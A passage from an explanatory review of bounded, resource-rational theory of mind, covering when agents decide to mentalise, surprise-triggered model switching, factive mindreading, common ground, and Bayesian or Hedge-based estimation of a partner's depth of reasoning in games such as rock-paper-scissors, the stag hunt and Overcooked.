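| Both know the same things | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.7 |

Swapping the two sophistications halves the mismatch term, so the rule reacts less when the other agent is the more capable one. (In the full model, a less sophisticated agent would also find solutions harder to derive, which would offset part of the drop.) An agent that wants to avoid exploitation needs the opposite, since more capable opponents can take advantage of it, as when the receiver in the ultimatum game lost money to a sender who reasoned more deeply than she did. The mismatch term can never exceed 1 when the agent is outmatched, but it has no upper limit when the agent is superior. The rule therefore favours mentalising most strongly with the least sophisticated opponents. Using the logarithm of the ratio would at least make the mismatch the same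 size in both directions.

The agent responds even less to a superior opponent because it assumes that others resemble it. If an agent with a sophistication of 0.4 sees signals that point to 0.8 but gives equal weight to its own level, it will estimate the opponent's level at 0.6, and the mismatch term will be only 0.33.

Gurney describes information asymmetry as a necessary condition for mentalising, but the rule simply adds it to the other terms. In the last row of the table, the agents have the same information, yet the agent would still mentalise if the threshold were 1.5. Multiplying the asymmetry by the total of the other terms would fix this, giving 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36 in the first case and zero in the last. Gurney acknowledges the discrepancy but keeps the sum for now because it is more flexible and because behaviour resembling mentalising occurs in a wide range of situations.

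A separate rule determines whether the agent trusts the result once it has mentalised. It accepts its conclusions if

λ₄ · OS + λ₅ · S − λ₆ · complexity > θ′

where OS is the strength of the signals it has observed. If the sum is too low, it discards them and relies on analysis or intuition instead. With weights of 1, signals of 0.6, a sophistication of 0.8 and a complexity of 0.5, the sum is 0.9. Raising the complexity to 0.9 lowers it to 0.5. Complexity thus makes the agent more likely to start mentalising, because solutions become harder to derive, and also more likely to throw the result away after paying for it.

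Gurney judges success by how accurately the agent understands the other, because people often act against what they know. A companion proposal, the Theory of Mind Utility, covers the mentalising itself. The causal model is untested. Its weights and thresholds have no values yet, and several of its functions have no specified form. The engagement rule also has no term for the resources mentalising uses or the gain expected from it, so a designer would have to build both into the threshold before calling the rule resource-rational. Gurney plans simulations to test whether selective mentalising can match the accuracy of other methods with less reasoning.

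An agent that decides against mentalising needs a simpler method to use instead. Such methods can be hard to distinguish from mentalising, as Gurney illustrates with an experiment on perspective-taking. People respond faster when a figure on the screen has the same view as they do, and the effect persists when an arrow replaces the figure. Psychologists long took the faster responses as evidence that people automatically adopt the figure's perspective, but a simpler process could also explain them.

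### Starting simple and switching when surprised

An agent could also begin with a model of the other person that takes little computation and replace it only when it stops working. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2019) tested this approach. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

Pöppel and Kopp recruited 122 people online to steer a figure through small mazes with up to four exits of different colours, and collected 687 completed runs. In one condition, players saw the whole maze and its only exit. In another, they saw the whole maze and four exits, but had to get close to the exits to find out which was the right colour. In the third, they saw where the exit was but only the part of the maze around them. When players could see everything, more than 83 per cent of runs were at most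 a fifth longer than the shortest possible route. This fell to about 32 per cent when they saw only part of the maze, and to under 8 per cent when the exits' colours were hidden.

To predict the player's next step, an observer has to infer what she is looking for and what she believes. Pöppel and Kopp's full model covers four possible goals and 24 possible arrangements of the exits. It also allows for the player either knowing the layout of the walls or knowing only what she has seen and assuming the rest is open floor. That makes 4 × 24 × 2 = 192 combinations. Three simpler models each treat something as known. In the simplest, the player knows everything the observer knows, so only her goal is uncertain.

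The switching method uses only these three simple models and never turns to the full one. It starts with the simplest and adds up its surprise at the player's moves. The surprise at a move a is

−log P(a)

where P(a) is the probability that the current model gave to that move. A move with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.05 adds about 3. When the total passes 20, the method checks which of the three models best explains all the moves so far, and adopts that one. It then raises the threshold by half, to avoid constant rechecking. An unbroken run of moves that were each 90 per cent likely would take 190 steps to trigger a check, while seven very unlikely moves would be enough.

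| Model | Everything visible | Exit colours hidden | Maze hidden | All runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 29.1 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 43.7 | 33.2 ms |
| Player knows everything | 13.8 | 75.4 | 54.6 | 47.8 | 1.2 ms |
| Player knows the maze only | 33.0 | 50.9 | 63.3 | 49.0 | 1.5 ms |
| Player knows the exits only | 22.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 45.6 | 1.4 ms |
| Switching | 13.1 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 34.2 | 2.6 ms |

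The first four columns of figures show the average surprise per run, so lower is better. Switching had the lowest average in every condition and took about a thirteenth of the full model's time. It did at least as well as the full model in 85 per cent of runs. The full model did poorly even though it allowed for every possibility the others did. It considered so many explanations that almost any move remained plausible, so it rarely made a firm prediction. The simple models predicted well when their assumptions held and badly otherwise.

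The average scores make the advantage look clearer than it is. Scores varied greatly from run to run, and when the exits' colours were hidden, switching and the full model scored almost the same. Pöppel and Kopp also note that the switching method gets the same score as whichever model it ends up using. It is therefore credited with explaining early moves using a model it adopted only later, which is easier than predicting them in advance. This scoring does not affect the time saved.

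How an agent measures surprise also matters. When two routes are equally good, neither can have a probability above 0.5, so the formula above registers surprise at a sensible move. Pöppel and Kopp therefore tried a second measure, log(1 + P_max − P(a)), where P_max is the probability of the likeliest move. It is zero for any move tied for likeliest. It gave similar results in the mazes, but it would be useless against the sender who poses as random in the ultimatum game. A receiver who believes the sender is random considers every offer equally likely, so no offer would count as surprising. The first measure would eventually trigger a check, but a receiver with no hypothesis for a strategic sender would have no better model to switch to.

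Pöppel and Kopp's observer only watches, and it always infers a goal, so it chooses how much of a mind to model rather than whether to model one. *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* (Schröder, Heinrich and Kopp, 2025) proposes an extension for agents that have to act while they observe. The setting is a video game in which partners cook in a shared kitchen. The agent's planner would request only the mental states it needs for its next decision. If that decision depends on whether the partner is heading for the tomatoes or the onions, the agent can largely ignore the rest of the kitchen. Schröder and colleagues were still building these agents when they published the proposal.

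They did observe pairs of people playing the game. In one case, two players reached a narrow corridor together, and one stepped aside while the other went straight through. This took about two seconds, and neither spoke. As Schröder and colleagues point out, the player who gave way may have predicted the other's intentions, followed a simple rule about movement, or done some of both.

People seem to start from what they know themselves. Roth, Marsella and Barsalou (2022), in *Cutting Corners in Theory of Mind*, showed 60 people a figure searching a maze for a book and asked which way it would turn next. Some participants could see where the book was and knew that the figure could not. They mostly explained their predictions from their own point of view, whereas those who had not seen the book mostly considered the figure's. Their predictions also tended to reflect their own point of view,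 but the difference was not statistically significant with only 20 people in each group. Roth (2024), in *Robust, efficient, dynamic Theory of Mind*, identifies stereotypes as another possible shortcut and argues that human mindreading is selective and incomplete because mental energy is limited.

### Tracking what others know

Assuming that the other person knows everything you know takes very little computation, but it fails whenever she has missed something. Tracking which facts she knows, without representing what she believes about the rest, takes slightly more. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, call this factive mindreading, because one can only know things that are true.

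Suppose Alice and Bob can both see an apple on a table. Alice could store a separate model of the room as Bob sees it, including his belief that there is an apple on the table. Or she could tag the apple in her own model of the room as something Bob knows about, which takes less memory. But if Bob mistakes the apple for an orange, the tag gives her no way to represent his mistake.

Quillien and Taylor-Davies wanted to find out when the tag is the better choice. In their model, someone puts an item in one of three boxes, and an actor may or may not see which. Sometimes the item then moves to a randomly chosen box, possibly the same one, while the actor isn't looking. The observer sees everything and has to predict which box the actor will open. Its capacity is limited, so it has to compress what it has seen into a summary. The best summary Z is the one that solves

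maximise I(Y; Z | L) subject to I(X; Z) ≤ K

Here I is mutual information, the measure used above for the buyer's choice of fruit. Y is the box the actor opens, X is what happened, L is where the item is now and K is the observer's capacity. We assume the observer knows L without needing the summary, because it tracks the item for its own purposes. A summary is therefore scored only on what it adds to that knowledge.

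Quillien and Taylor-Davies did not program any particular strategy. They computed the best summary for each capacity, and in many settings the observers with low capacity turned out to track knowledge and ignore the content of beliefs. In the main example, the actor sees the item placed 20 per cent of the time, and the item moves unseen 5 per cent of the time. The possible cases then come up with these frequencies:

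| What happened | Frequency | Forecast from tracking knowledge | What the actor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor did not see the item placed | 80% | any box | picks any box |
| The actor saw it placed, and it stayed there | 19% | the item's box | opens the item's box |
| The actor saw it placed, and it moved to another box | 0.67% | any box | opens the original box |
| The actor saw it placed, and it left and came back | 0.33% | any box | opens the item's box |

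The forecasts are slightly idealised, because a low-capacity observer's summary is noisy. Even so, tracking knowledge goes wrong in only about 1 per cent of cases. It also needs little capacity, since recording whether the actor knows takes at most one bit. Recording which of three boxes she has in mind takes up to 1.6 bits, and more if there are more boxes.

A low-capacity observer makes mistakes like those of non-human primates. It fails the second-last case in the table, which is the Sally story, because it expects that the actor might open any of the boxes. Monkeys find every outcome about equally surprising in such a test. The last case is more revealing because the actor's belief is true only by luck. The low-capacity observer cancels the tag when the item leaves its box and can't restore it when the item returns, so it again expects that the actor might try any box. Chimpanzees and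 rhesus macaques also fail this test, though they pass a closely matched one in which the actor knows where the item is. An observer with no capacity does better in the last case than the low-capacity one, because it always leans towards the item's true location.

Observers with more capacity passed all the tests. But when unseen moves were rare, they still tracked knowledge by default and represented a belief only if it was false or accidentally true. This resembles the switching method in the mazes, although nobody designed the observers to work this way. Human adults may do something similar. Quillien and Taylor-Davies cite experiments in which people judged what someone knows at least as quickly as what she believes, which would be odd if they had to work out the belief first.

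The savings depend on two conditions, because factive mindreading did not emerge when the observer was penalised for tracking the item's location or when false beliefs were common. It is therefore of limited use against an opponent who tries to create false beliefs. It also offers little help to the fruit seller, who needs to find out what the buyer wants.

Desire also raises a problem for the wider theory. A common explanation for why knowledge is easier to attribute than belief is that beliefs can diverge from reality, so the observer has to represent them separately. In *Desire, Decoupling, and Factive Mentalizing*, deAlwis objects that desires also diverge from reality, yet people attribute them quickly and from an early age. Quillien and Taylor-Davies leave goals and desires for future work. Their model also fails to reproduce young children's typical error of confidently expecting Sally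 to look where the ball really is.

### Common ground with a partner

Partners with enough common ground, meaning information they share and know they share, may be able to stop modelling each other for long periods. Drivers in the same country all know which side of the road to use and expect others to know it too, so they can pass each other without thinking about anyone's beliefs. They wonder what another driver is thinking only if he comes towards them on the wrong side. If Dana and Omar's narrow road had a sign showing who has priority, neither would need to reason about the other.

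In *Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction*, Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn simulated how two agents might establish common ground without talking. The agents play a cooperative card game with 98 cards, numbered 2 to 99, and four piles, two that count up and two that count down. Together they try to get rid of as many cards as possible. Each has to play at least two cards per turn and cannot reveal the rest. Suppose a rising pile has reached 57 and one player holds the 59. If her partner plays the 60 there, she can no longer play her card on that pile. Playing many cards at once can therefore block a partner, but a player who waits too long can get stuck.

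Each agent has an adjustable setting for how readily it plays extra cards. Over 100 rounds of 50 games, it tracks how readily its partner plays them and adjusts its own setting in response. When its partner's behaviour has stopped changing and its own adjustments no longer improve the score, the agent treats the two as having common ground and stops updating.

Pairs that reached this point together kept scoring between 87 and 90, even though every game used a freshly shuffled deck. Before then, adapting to the partner was worth the effort. Over 30 rounds, pairs that collaborated scored about 2.6 points more on average than pairs that played selfishly, a small but highly significant difference.

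The agents had little theory of mind to give up, since they adjusted a number in response to each other's play and formed no explicit beliefs about each other's beliefs. On the scale used here, that is close to order 0. The simulation shows that two agents can safely stop adapting once they have settled into a stable pattern. It provides weaker evidence that they could do without the more computationally demanding reasoning that an IPOMDP agent performs.

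It also shows that play suffers if an agent stops modelling its partner too early. When one agent wrongly assumed common ground while its partner was still adjusting, their play slowly declined into a solo strategy. When both were wrong, it declined rapidly. An agent could recover only by modelling its partner again, but these agents had no mechanism to prompt this. Even a pair that agreed at the right moment could be stuck with a mediocre strategy, since neither would notice a better one. Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest letting the agents tell each other when experience points to a better strategy, so that both can start adapting again.

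## How can an agent work out how deeply the other is reasoning?

An agent that models another agent should ideally reason exactly one step further than the other does. To do this, it has to estimate the other's order of reasoning, usually from its behavior alone. One move is rarely enough evidence, because agents reasoning at different orders can make the same move, as on Dana and Omar's narrow road.

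### Updating a belief about the other's order

The usual method is Bayes' rule. The agent gives each possible order a probability and works out what an agent of each order would be likely to do next. When the other moves, the orders that made this move likely gain probability at the expense of the rest:

B′(k) = P(a | k) · B(k) / Σ_j P(a | j) · B(j)

B(k) is the old probability that the other reasons at order k, P(a | k) is the chance that an order-k agent would make move a, and B′(k) is the new probability. Before its next move, the agent weights each order's prediction by that order's probability, averages the predictions, and chooses the best response to the average.

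Suppose Dana and Omar play rock-paper-scissors, and both have mostly played rock so far. If Omar is an order-0 player, he sticks to his habits and plays rock again. At order 1, he expects rock from Dana and plays paper. At order 2, he expects Dana to answer his rock with paper, so he plays scissors. Suppose also that a player makes the move that fits his order 80 per cent of the time, and each of the other two moves 10 per cent of the time. Dana initially gives each order a probability of a third. If Omar plays paper, her probability for order 1 rises to 0.8 and the other two fall to 0.1 each. If his next move also fits only order 1, her probability for order 1 rises to 0.97.

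Averaging the predictions helps when no order is much more likely than the others. Suppose Dana gives order 0 a probability of 0.4 and orders 1 and 2 a probability of 0.3 each. She has lately played paper, and Omar has played rock. Ignoring the noise, he will repeat rock at order 0 and play scissors at orders 1 and 2. If Dana acts only on the most likely order, she plays paper and loses 60 per cent of the time. The averaged prediction gives scissors a probability of 0.6, so she would instead play rock, which wins 60 per cent of the time and otherwise draws.

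### Hunting stags and rabbits

Yoshida and colleagues applied this kind of inference to the stag hunt, a game in which a hunter can catch a rabbit alone but needs a partner to catch a stag, which is worth more. An order-0 hunter ("first-order" in their numbering) ignores the other's goals, so she goes for the rabbit unless the other is near the stag. The higher their order, the more hunters count on each other and head for the stag.

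In their simulations, the hunters start at position 1 on a line of 16 positions, with the rabbit at position 4 and the stag at position 12. A hunter therefore walks the same way at first, whichever animal she is after. An observer needed about 60 moves to identify a hunter's order of reasoning when that order was fixed.

Yoshida and colleagues then let both hunters estimate each other's order and adjust their own. Each hunter tries to reason one order above the other, so without a limit their orders would keep climbing. The model therefore caps the orders each hunter considers possible, at 3 for one and 2 for the other. After about 20 moves, the hunter with the higher cap had identified the other's order and was playing one above it, and both were reasoning deeply enough to cooperate.

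These hunters act on the single most likely order instead of the average. They also assume that the other's order never changes, so they give old moves as much weight as new ones and are slow to notice a change. In Dana's game, each round that fits order 1 and not order 2 multiplies the odds in favor of order 1 by eight. If Omar plays that way for ten rounds and then moves up to order 2, she needs ten more rounds to consider the two orders equally likely. The agents of de Weerd and colleagues adapt faster because their confidence rule gives old rounds less and less weight, but this also means that a few untypical moves can overturn a good estimate.

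To see whether people do anything similar, Yoshida and colleagues had six volunteers hunt in a maze with a computer partner. A rabbit was worth 10 points to whoever caught it, a stag was worth 20 to each hunter, and every move cost a point. One version of the partner reasoned at order 0 and the other at order 4. The researchers then compared 16 explanations of the volunteers' choices. In half of them, the volunteers reasoned at a fixed order, and in the other half they estimated their partner's order and adapted to it. The adaptive explanations fitted better. In the best one, the volunteers allowed for partners of up to order 4, the highest order they played with.

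That is much deeper than the one or two steps that Camerer and colleagues estimated for most games. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that people plan more carefully when they will meet the same partner again. The exact figure is unreliable, though, because it comes from the pooled choices of six people. Strategies from order 3 upwards are also nearly identical in the simulated hunt, so a hunter who reasons very deeply behaves much like one who reasons moderately deeply.

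A hunter may also chase the stag because she cares about her partner. Yoshida and colleagues show mathematically that two hunters who never model each other, but value each other's rewards in the right way, can settle into exactly the same behaviour as two selfish hunters who reason deeply. The two pairs behave differently only before they settle, because a hunter who cares about her partner follows the same strategy with every partner, while one who models her partner adjusts. An agent that is wrong about what the other wants could therefore mistake concern for a partner for deep reasoning.

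Estimating how deeply someone else is thinking may be a separate skill from thinking deeply. *New approaches to investigating social gestures in autism spectrum disorder* (Kishida, Li and colleagues, 2012) describes a later stag-hunt study of autistic people by Yoshida and colleagues. The severity of participants' symptoms was related to a measure of how well they inferred their partner's sophistication, but not to a separate measure of how well they planned ahead. The planning measure was related to their intelligence scores.

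### How well do people adapt?

Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence about people in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*. They recruited 553 people to play variants of rock-paper-scissors and used a model called Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment (CHASE) to analyse their choices.

The model starts from an order-0 player who tends to repeat her own recent moves. Each move a has an attraction A(a), which changes after every round:

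A′(a) = A(a) + α · (I(a) − A(a))

I(a) is 1 for the move she has just made and 0 for the others, and α sets how much the latest move counts. If α is 0.5 and all three attractions start at 0.33, playing rock once raises its attraction to 0.67, and playing it again raises it to 0.83. She is more likely to choose a move with a higher attraction. Higher-order players respond to this tendency, or to the response to it, and so on, with some noise at each step.

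An adaptive player in CHASE then applies Bayes' rule to all the orders below her own maximum and responds to the average prediction, as Dana did. People differ in how much they learn from the same evidence, so the model replaces each likelihood P(a | k) with one proportional to exp(γ · P(a | k)), where γ is the player's sensitivity. When Omar played paper, the likelihoods were 0.8 for order 1 and 0.1 for each of the others, a ratio of 8 to 1. If Dana's γ is 3, the ratio stays at about 8 to 1. If her γ is 1, the ratio falls to about 2 to 1, and her probability for order 1 rises only to 0.5.

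People played each other in some of the nine sub-studies and computer opponents in others. The computer opponents followed the rules of CHASE but stayed at order 0, 1 or 2 throughout a block of 40 rounds. Participants rated them as no less human than real people. Buergi and colleagues also varied the number of possible moves, the payoffs and whether the screen displayed earlier rounds.

More than 95 per cent of participants adapted to their computer opponents, and about 80 per cent did so at all three orders. In the two experiments that tested this most directly, with 86 people, average scores were above chance against every kind of opponent but fell as the opponent's order rose. People also took slightly longer over moves that the model attributed to deeper reasoning. For 79 per cent of them, the best-fitting maximum depth of reasoning was order 3, which is just enough to beat an order-2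 opponent. Since no computer opponent required more, we can't tell from these experiments how much deeper people could have reasoned.

Buergi and colleagues compared CHASE with several rivals:

- reinforcement learning, which repeats moves that have paid off
- fictitious play, which counts the opponent's moves and responds to the most frequent ones
- experience-weighted attraction, which mixes the two
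- a model with a confidence rule like that of de Weerd and colleagues.

Across the whole sample, the probability that CHASE best described more people than any rival model was 1.00 to two decimal places, and it exceeded 0.61 in every sub-study. The computer opponents were built on CHASE, which might have favoured it, but the result was just as clear when people played each other. Simulated players that used CHASE also reproduced the way participants moved towards the right counter-strategy during a block, while those that used the rival models did not. CHASE could still be wrong about many individuals, because these probabilities only concern which model best describes the most people.

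The model also measures how much a player's belief about her opponent's order changes in each round, using the same measure that Alon and colleagues used for the fruit seller. For Dana, it would be 0.46 after Omar's first paper and 0.13 after the second. Participants' estimated updates also shrank over the course of a block. Buergi and colleagues trained a program to predict the size of these updates from brain scans of 48 players. For people excluded from its training, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.82 with the model's figures, and in a new group of 47 the correlation was 0.67. The brain therefore seems to register something like a change of mind about how the opponent reasons, although both sets of figures rely on the model's definition of such a change. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has since applied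 CHASE to language models.

People adapt less well to another agent if they don't know they are facing one. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had 26 people do the same task twice, believing once that they were playing hide and seek with other participants and once that they were choosing between slot machines. Both times, they faced computer agents of orders 0, 1 and 2, and a random sequence that favoured one option. Over 60 rounds, they won an average of 1.8 more rounds than they lost when they thought they were playing people, but lost 1.3 more than they won when they thought they were gambling. The gap was widest against the order-1 agent and disappeared against the random sequence, so greater effort in the social version can't easily explain it.

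These margins are small, and participants only broke even with the order-2 agent. Its counterpart in the study by Buergi and colleagues was easier to beat, perhaps because it always reasoned the same way, whereas Devaine and colleagues' agent estimated how the participant reasoned. Their participants also had only 1.3 seconds for each choice.

It is hard to predict who will be good at this. Devaine and colleagues found no link between success in their game and scores on seven other tests, including three standard tests of theory of mind. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making* (Nguyen, Flagg and Gonzalez, 2025) compared a range of such tests with results in rock-paper-scissors. Only a questionnaire about nested beliefs was even moderately associated with good decisions.

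### A partner that adjusts its order

A player who misjudges the other's order of reasoning loses to the other in competition, while in cooperation both players lose. Mu and colleagues measured how much they lose and built an adaptive agent, A-ToM, to prevent the loss. They used the language model LLaMA-3.3-70B to make every decision, including those of imagined partners.

On each turn, the adaptive agent goes through four steps:

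1. It simulates three hypothetical partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and notes what each would do next.
2. It picks one of these predictions, based on how accurate each hypothetical partner has been so far.
3. It makes the move that goes best with the predicted one.
4. It observes what the real partner did and updates the three records.

Mu and colleagues tried two methods for the second step, both of which come from research on how to combine the advice of several experts. Follow-the-Leader counts each hypothetical partner's mistakes and trusts whichever has made the fewest. Hedge gives each a weight w, which starts at 1, and updates it after every round:

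w′(k) = w(k) · e^(−η · ℓ(k))

The loss ℓ(k) is 1 if order k's prediction was wrong and 0 if it was correct. Mu and colleagues set the learning rate η to 1, so each wrong prediction cuts that order's weight to 37 per cent of its previous value. The agent then picks an order at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose only order 1 predicts correctly in the first three rounds. Its weight stays at 1, while the weights of the other two orders each fall to e^(−3), or about 0.05. The probability of picking order 1 is then 1 ÷ (1 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 0.91, up from 0.33 at the start, 0.58 after one round and 0.79 after two.

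This is a simplified form of Bayes' rule. When one order predicts correctly and another doesn't, the first order's odds against the second rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7, compared with 8 in Dana's game. Hedge uses only whether each prediction was right, so an order that gave the actual move nearly the same probability as its first choice loses as much weight as one that ruled it out. But the agent needs only a single predicted move from the language model and no probabilities.

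### What happens when the orders don't fit?

Mu and colleagues first paired agents of fixed orders. In their simplest game, each player chooses A or B in each of 15 rounds. Both get 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same, so the maximum score is 75 points each. The game starts just after a round in which they chose the same.

Suppose both players have just chosen A. An order-0 player assumes the other will choose A again, so she switches to B. An order-1 player expects the other to switch, so she stays with A. An order-2 player expects the other to stay, so she switches. Two order-1 players therefore both stay every round, and two order-0 players both switch every round. An order-0 player and an order-2 player also fail to coordinate, because both switch. Pairs whose orders differ by exactly one, which Mu and colleagues call aligned, coordinate at once.

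They tested a second version in which players saw running totals of each other's choices instead of only the last one. They also used two navigation games, in which the agents had to reach their goals without blocking each other, and the cooking game Overcooked. The table shows average points for the matrix games, where higher is better, and average steps for the navigation games and Overcooked, where lower is better. Pairs that failed to finish were counted as taking the maximum number of steps, which was 30 in the navigation games and 100 in Overcooked.

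| Pair | Matrix game, last choice shown | Matrix game, totals shown | Navigation | Navigation, narrower | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed orders, misaligned | 0 | 0–22 | 23–30 | 30 | 84–100 |
| Fixed orders, aligned | 75 | 75 | 6 | 7–8 | 44–51 |
| Follow-the-Leader with a fixed order | 70–75 | 70–75 | 6–8 | 7–11 | 44–52 |
| Hedge with a fixed order | 70–73 | 70–73 | 6–8 | 8–10 | 46–58 |
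| Two Follow-the-Leader agents | 0 | 0 | 21 | 27 | 51 |
| Two Hedge agents | 68 | 64 | 8 | 9 | 51 |

The misaligned pairs in the first game scored zero because each player's reasoning always led to the same choice as the other's. Two players who tossed coins instead of reasoning would score 37.5 on average.

With partners of fixed order, the adaptive agent did nearly as well as an agent of the right order. In the matrix games, the Follow-the-Leader version scored 75 with partners of orders 0 and 2, and 70 with a partner of order 1. One failed round would explain the missing 5 points if the agent began by assuming order 0. Hedge learned a little more slowly because it sometimes picks an order to which it gives a low probability.

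The matrix games are a weak test of depth, though, because the agent only has to find out whether its partner stays or switches after a failed round, which an agent with no theory of mind could learn by watching. Overcooked is more demanding. In one game that Mu and colleagues describe in detail, the cooks' tasks did not interfere for the first four steps, and the adaptive agent learned nothing about its partner's order. At the fifth step, both needed to approach the pot. An order-0 partner tried to move into the same space as the agent, whereas an order-1 partner waited. The agent updated its weights and behaved accordingly from then on. A collision in a virtual kitchen does little harm, but on the narrow road Dana might learn Omar's order only when they are about to collide.

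Mu and colleagues also had the agents cook with a simple planning program and an agent trained by reinforcement learning, neither of which used a language model. When they mixed all the types of agent, the two adaptive versions finished in 48 and 49 steps on average, while agents of fixed order needed 56 to 65. The agent trained by reinforcement learning also finished in 49, although it does not explicitly estimate any agent's order. Adapting was therefore clearly better than keeping to one order, but not clearly better than ordinary training for this game.

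Alignment also matters less when there are more ways to succeed. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the matrix game, so that two of the three choices would go well with any choice the partner made, and raised the setting that controls how random the language model's answers are. In the version where players saw only the last choice, misaligned pairs scored between 41 and 66, and aligned pairs between 47 and 74. Random choice would average 50. They conclude that alignment is most important when the best joint action is clear and the agents are rational. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear how much each contributed. The result does suggest that the dramatic failures in the two-option game would be rarer in everyday tasks with human partners, who are noisy and can often succeed in several ways, although none of these experiments included human partners.

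### When both agents adapt

The adaptive agent scored worst when it played a copy of itself. Two Follow-the-Leader agents scored zero in the matrix games, and we can explain this if we assume that they break ties in favour of the lowest order.

Both agents have just chosen A. Each starts by treating the other as order 0, expects it to switch, and stays with A. Each then sees that the other stayed, which only order 1 predicted, so each now treats the other as order 1. They expect each other to stay again, and both switch to B. Order 1 was wrong this time, so all three orders now have one mistake each, and both agents go back to order 0 and repeat the cycle. Each agent's prediction is wrong in every round, although any single order would have been right half the time.

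Hedge escapes because it picks orders at random. In the first round, each agent has a two-thirds chance of following order 0 or 2 and staying, and a one-third chance of following order 1 and switching, so the chance that they choose differently is 4/9, or 44 per cent. Once they choose differently, every order predicts that the partner will repeat its choice, so the agents stay coordinated. The average of 68 points means that they usually lost only one or two rounds before coordinating.

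Mathematical results about the two methods support the same conclusion. They concern regret, the number of extra mistakes an agent makes compared with always trusting whichever order of reasoning turns out to be best. Follow-the-Leader's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but only in stable settings. Hedge's regret grows at most in proportion to √(T · log N) over T rounds with N candidate orders, however the partner behaves. But an agent with low regret can still predict badly if none of its candidate orders resembles the partner.

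In Overcooked, pairs of Follow-the-Leader agents did about as well as pairs of Hedge agents, probably because a more complicated task gives the two agents more chances to start behaving differently from each other. Still, a developer who sells many copies of one agent should expect them to meet, and adding some randomness is an easy precaution.

A more thorough solution would be to model the other agent as also estimating its partner's order and adjusting its own. In CHASE, A-ToM and the stag-hunt model, the agent adjusts its own order but treats the other's as fixed. Yoshida and colleagues point out that dropping this assumption would bring back the infinite regress, since each agent would have to estimate how the other is estimating it. They also expect that a model of deception would need to drop the assumption.

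### Orders that no data can separate

Observing an agent for longer does not always reveal how deeply it is reasoning. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives the condition for identifying a player's order from her move: every order in the range must lead to a different move. Many familiar games don't meet this condition. Suppose two people have to divide ten identical items. Each says how many she wants, and neither gets anything if the claims add up to more than ten. If an order-0 player claims six, an order-1 player claims the remaining four, and an order-2 player claims six. Since order-0 and order-2 players make the same claim, we can't tell them apart however many claims we observe.

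With a limited number of moves, the sequence of choices from one order to the next must eventually repeat. A single round can separate at most two orders on the narrow road and three in rock-paper-scissors. Zhang and Sarkar designed a game that separates ten. Five players in a ring each choose a number up to 20. Each gets a large bonus for choosing exactly 3 below the number of the neighbour on one side, and a smaller bonus for choosing exactly 7 above the number of the neighbour on the other side. If order 0 chooses 20, orders 1 to 9 choose 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, and order 10 chooses 20 again.

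Over repeated play, an agent can distinguish orders that predict the same move in one round, provided that their predictions change with the history of play. While Dana has mostly been playing paper and Omar rock, she can't tell whether he is reasoning at order 1 or order 2, because Omar would play scissors at either. If she plays rock for a few rounds, the two orders will predict different moves. She may lose some points by doing this, and it also changes what Omar learns about her. None of the adaptive agents in this section would run such a test, because they all choose moves based on their current beliefs, without considering what they could learn from a move.

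If two orders always predict the same moves in a game, confusing them does no harm in that game. The Follow-the-Leader agent got the same score with order-0 and order-2 partners in the matrix games. But the mistake can matter when an agent uses its estimate in a different situation. If Dana decides from a few encounters on the road that Omar is an order-0 driver, she could be badly wrong about him in a game where order-0 and order-2 players behave differently.

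An agent can settle such ties by assuming the lowest order that fits, as de Weerd and colleagues' agents do. Mu and colleagues reason similarly about the Overcooked agent trained by reinforcement learning. The Hedge version gave that agent an average weight of 0.55 for order 0 and 0.36 for order 2. Mu and colleagues conclude that the agent has no real theory of mind, because reasoning at orders 0 and 2 sometimes leads to the same decision. This explanation is simpler and probably correct for an agent trained that way, but the weights alone don't rule out order 2.

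The estimate also depends on what an order-0 player is assumed to do. In CHASE, an order-0 player repeats her own moves, and an order-1 player predicts her opponent's next move from his past moves and responds to it. De Weerd and colleagues call a player who predicts in this way order 0, so by their count most participants who reached order 3 in CHASE would be closer to order 2. Buergi and colleagues tested CHASE's order-0 player against alternatives, such as one who learns from rewards, and found that tracking past moves explained people's choices best. An agent in a new kind of situation has no such data to help it choose which order-0 behavior to assume.

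### Adapting without saving effort

The A-ToM agent adapts its order but doesn't reduce its reasoning, because it simulates all three hypothetical partners on every turn. Simulating an order-0 partner takes one decision. An order-1 partner takes two, because the agent must first simulate what that partner expects, and an order-2 partner takes three. If each decision requires one query to the language model and the agent reuses none of them, it makes six queries to predict its partner and a seventh to choose its own move. An agent fixed at order 2 makes only three, so adapting takes more than twice as many queries, even if the partner turns out to be order 0 and the best response needs only two.

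Reusing the simulated decisions that overlap would reduce the total to six. The agent could save more by dropping hypothetical partners whose predictions have been much less accurate. If only one order keeps predicting correctly, Hedge gives it 99 per cent of the weight after five rounds, but the agent keeps simulating the other two until the game ends. It could simulate only the order with the most weight and bring the others back when that order's predictions start to fail, much as Pöppel and Kopp's observer switched models only after enough surprising moves.

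## How many levels are worth their cost?

An agent that knows how deeply the other reasons still has to decide whether reasoning one order deeper is worth the effort. When little is at stake, a rough guess may be good enough. The usual rule in economics is to continue an activity until the next unit of it would cost more than it brings in. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2016) applies this rule to thinking.

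### Stopping when the next step costs too much

The main example is a game in which two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. If both name the same number, each gets an extra 10. An order-0 player ignores the other and names 20. An order-1 player expects 20 and names 19, which would earn her 39. An order-2 player expects 19 and names 18, and so on down to 11.

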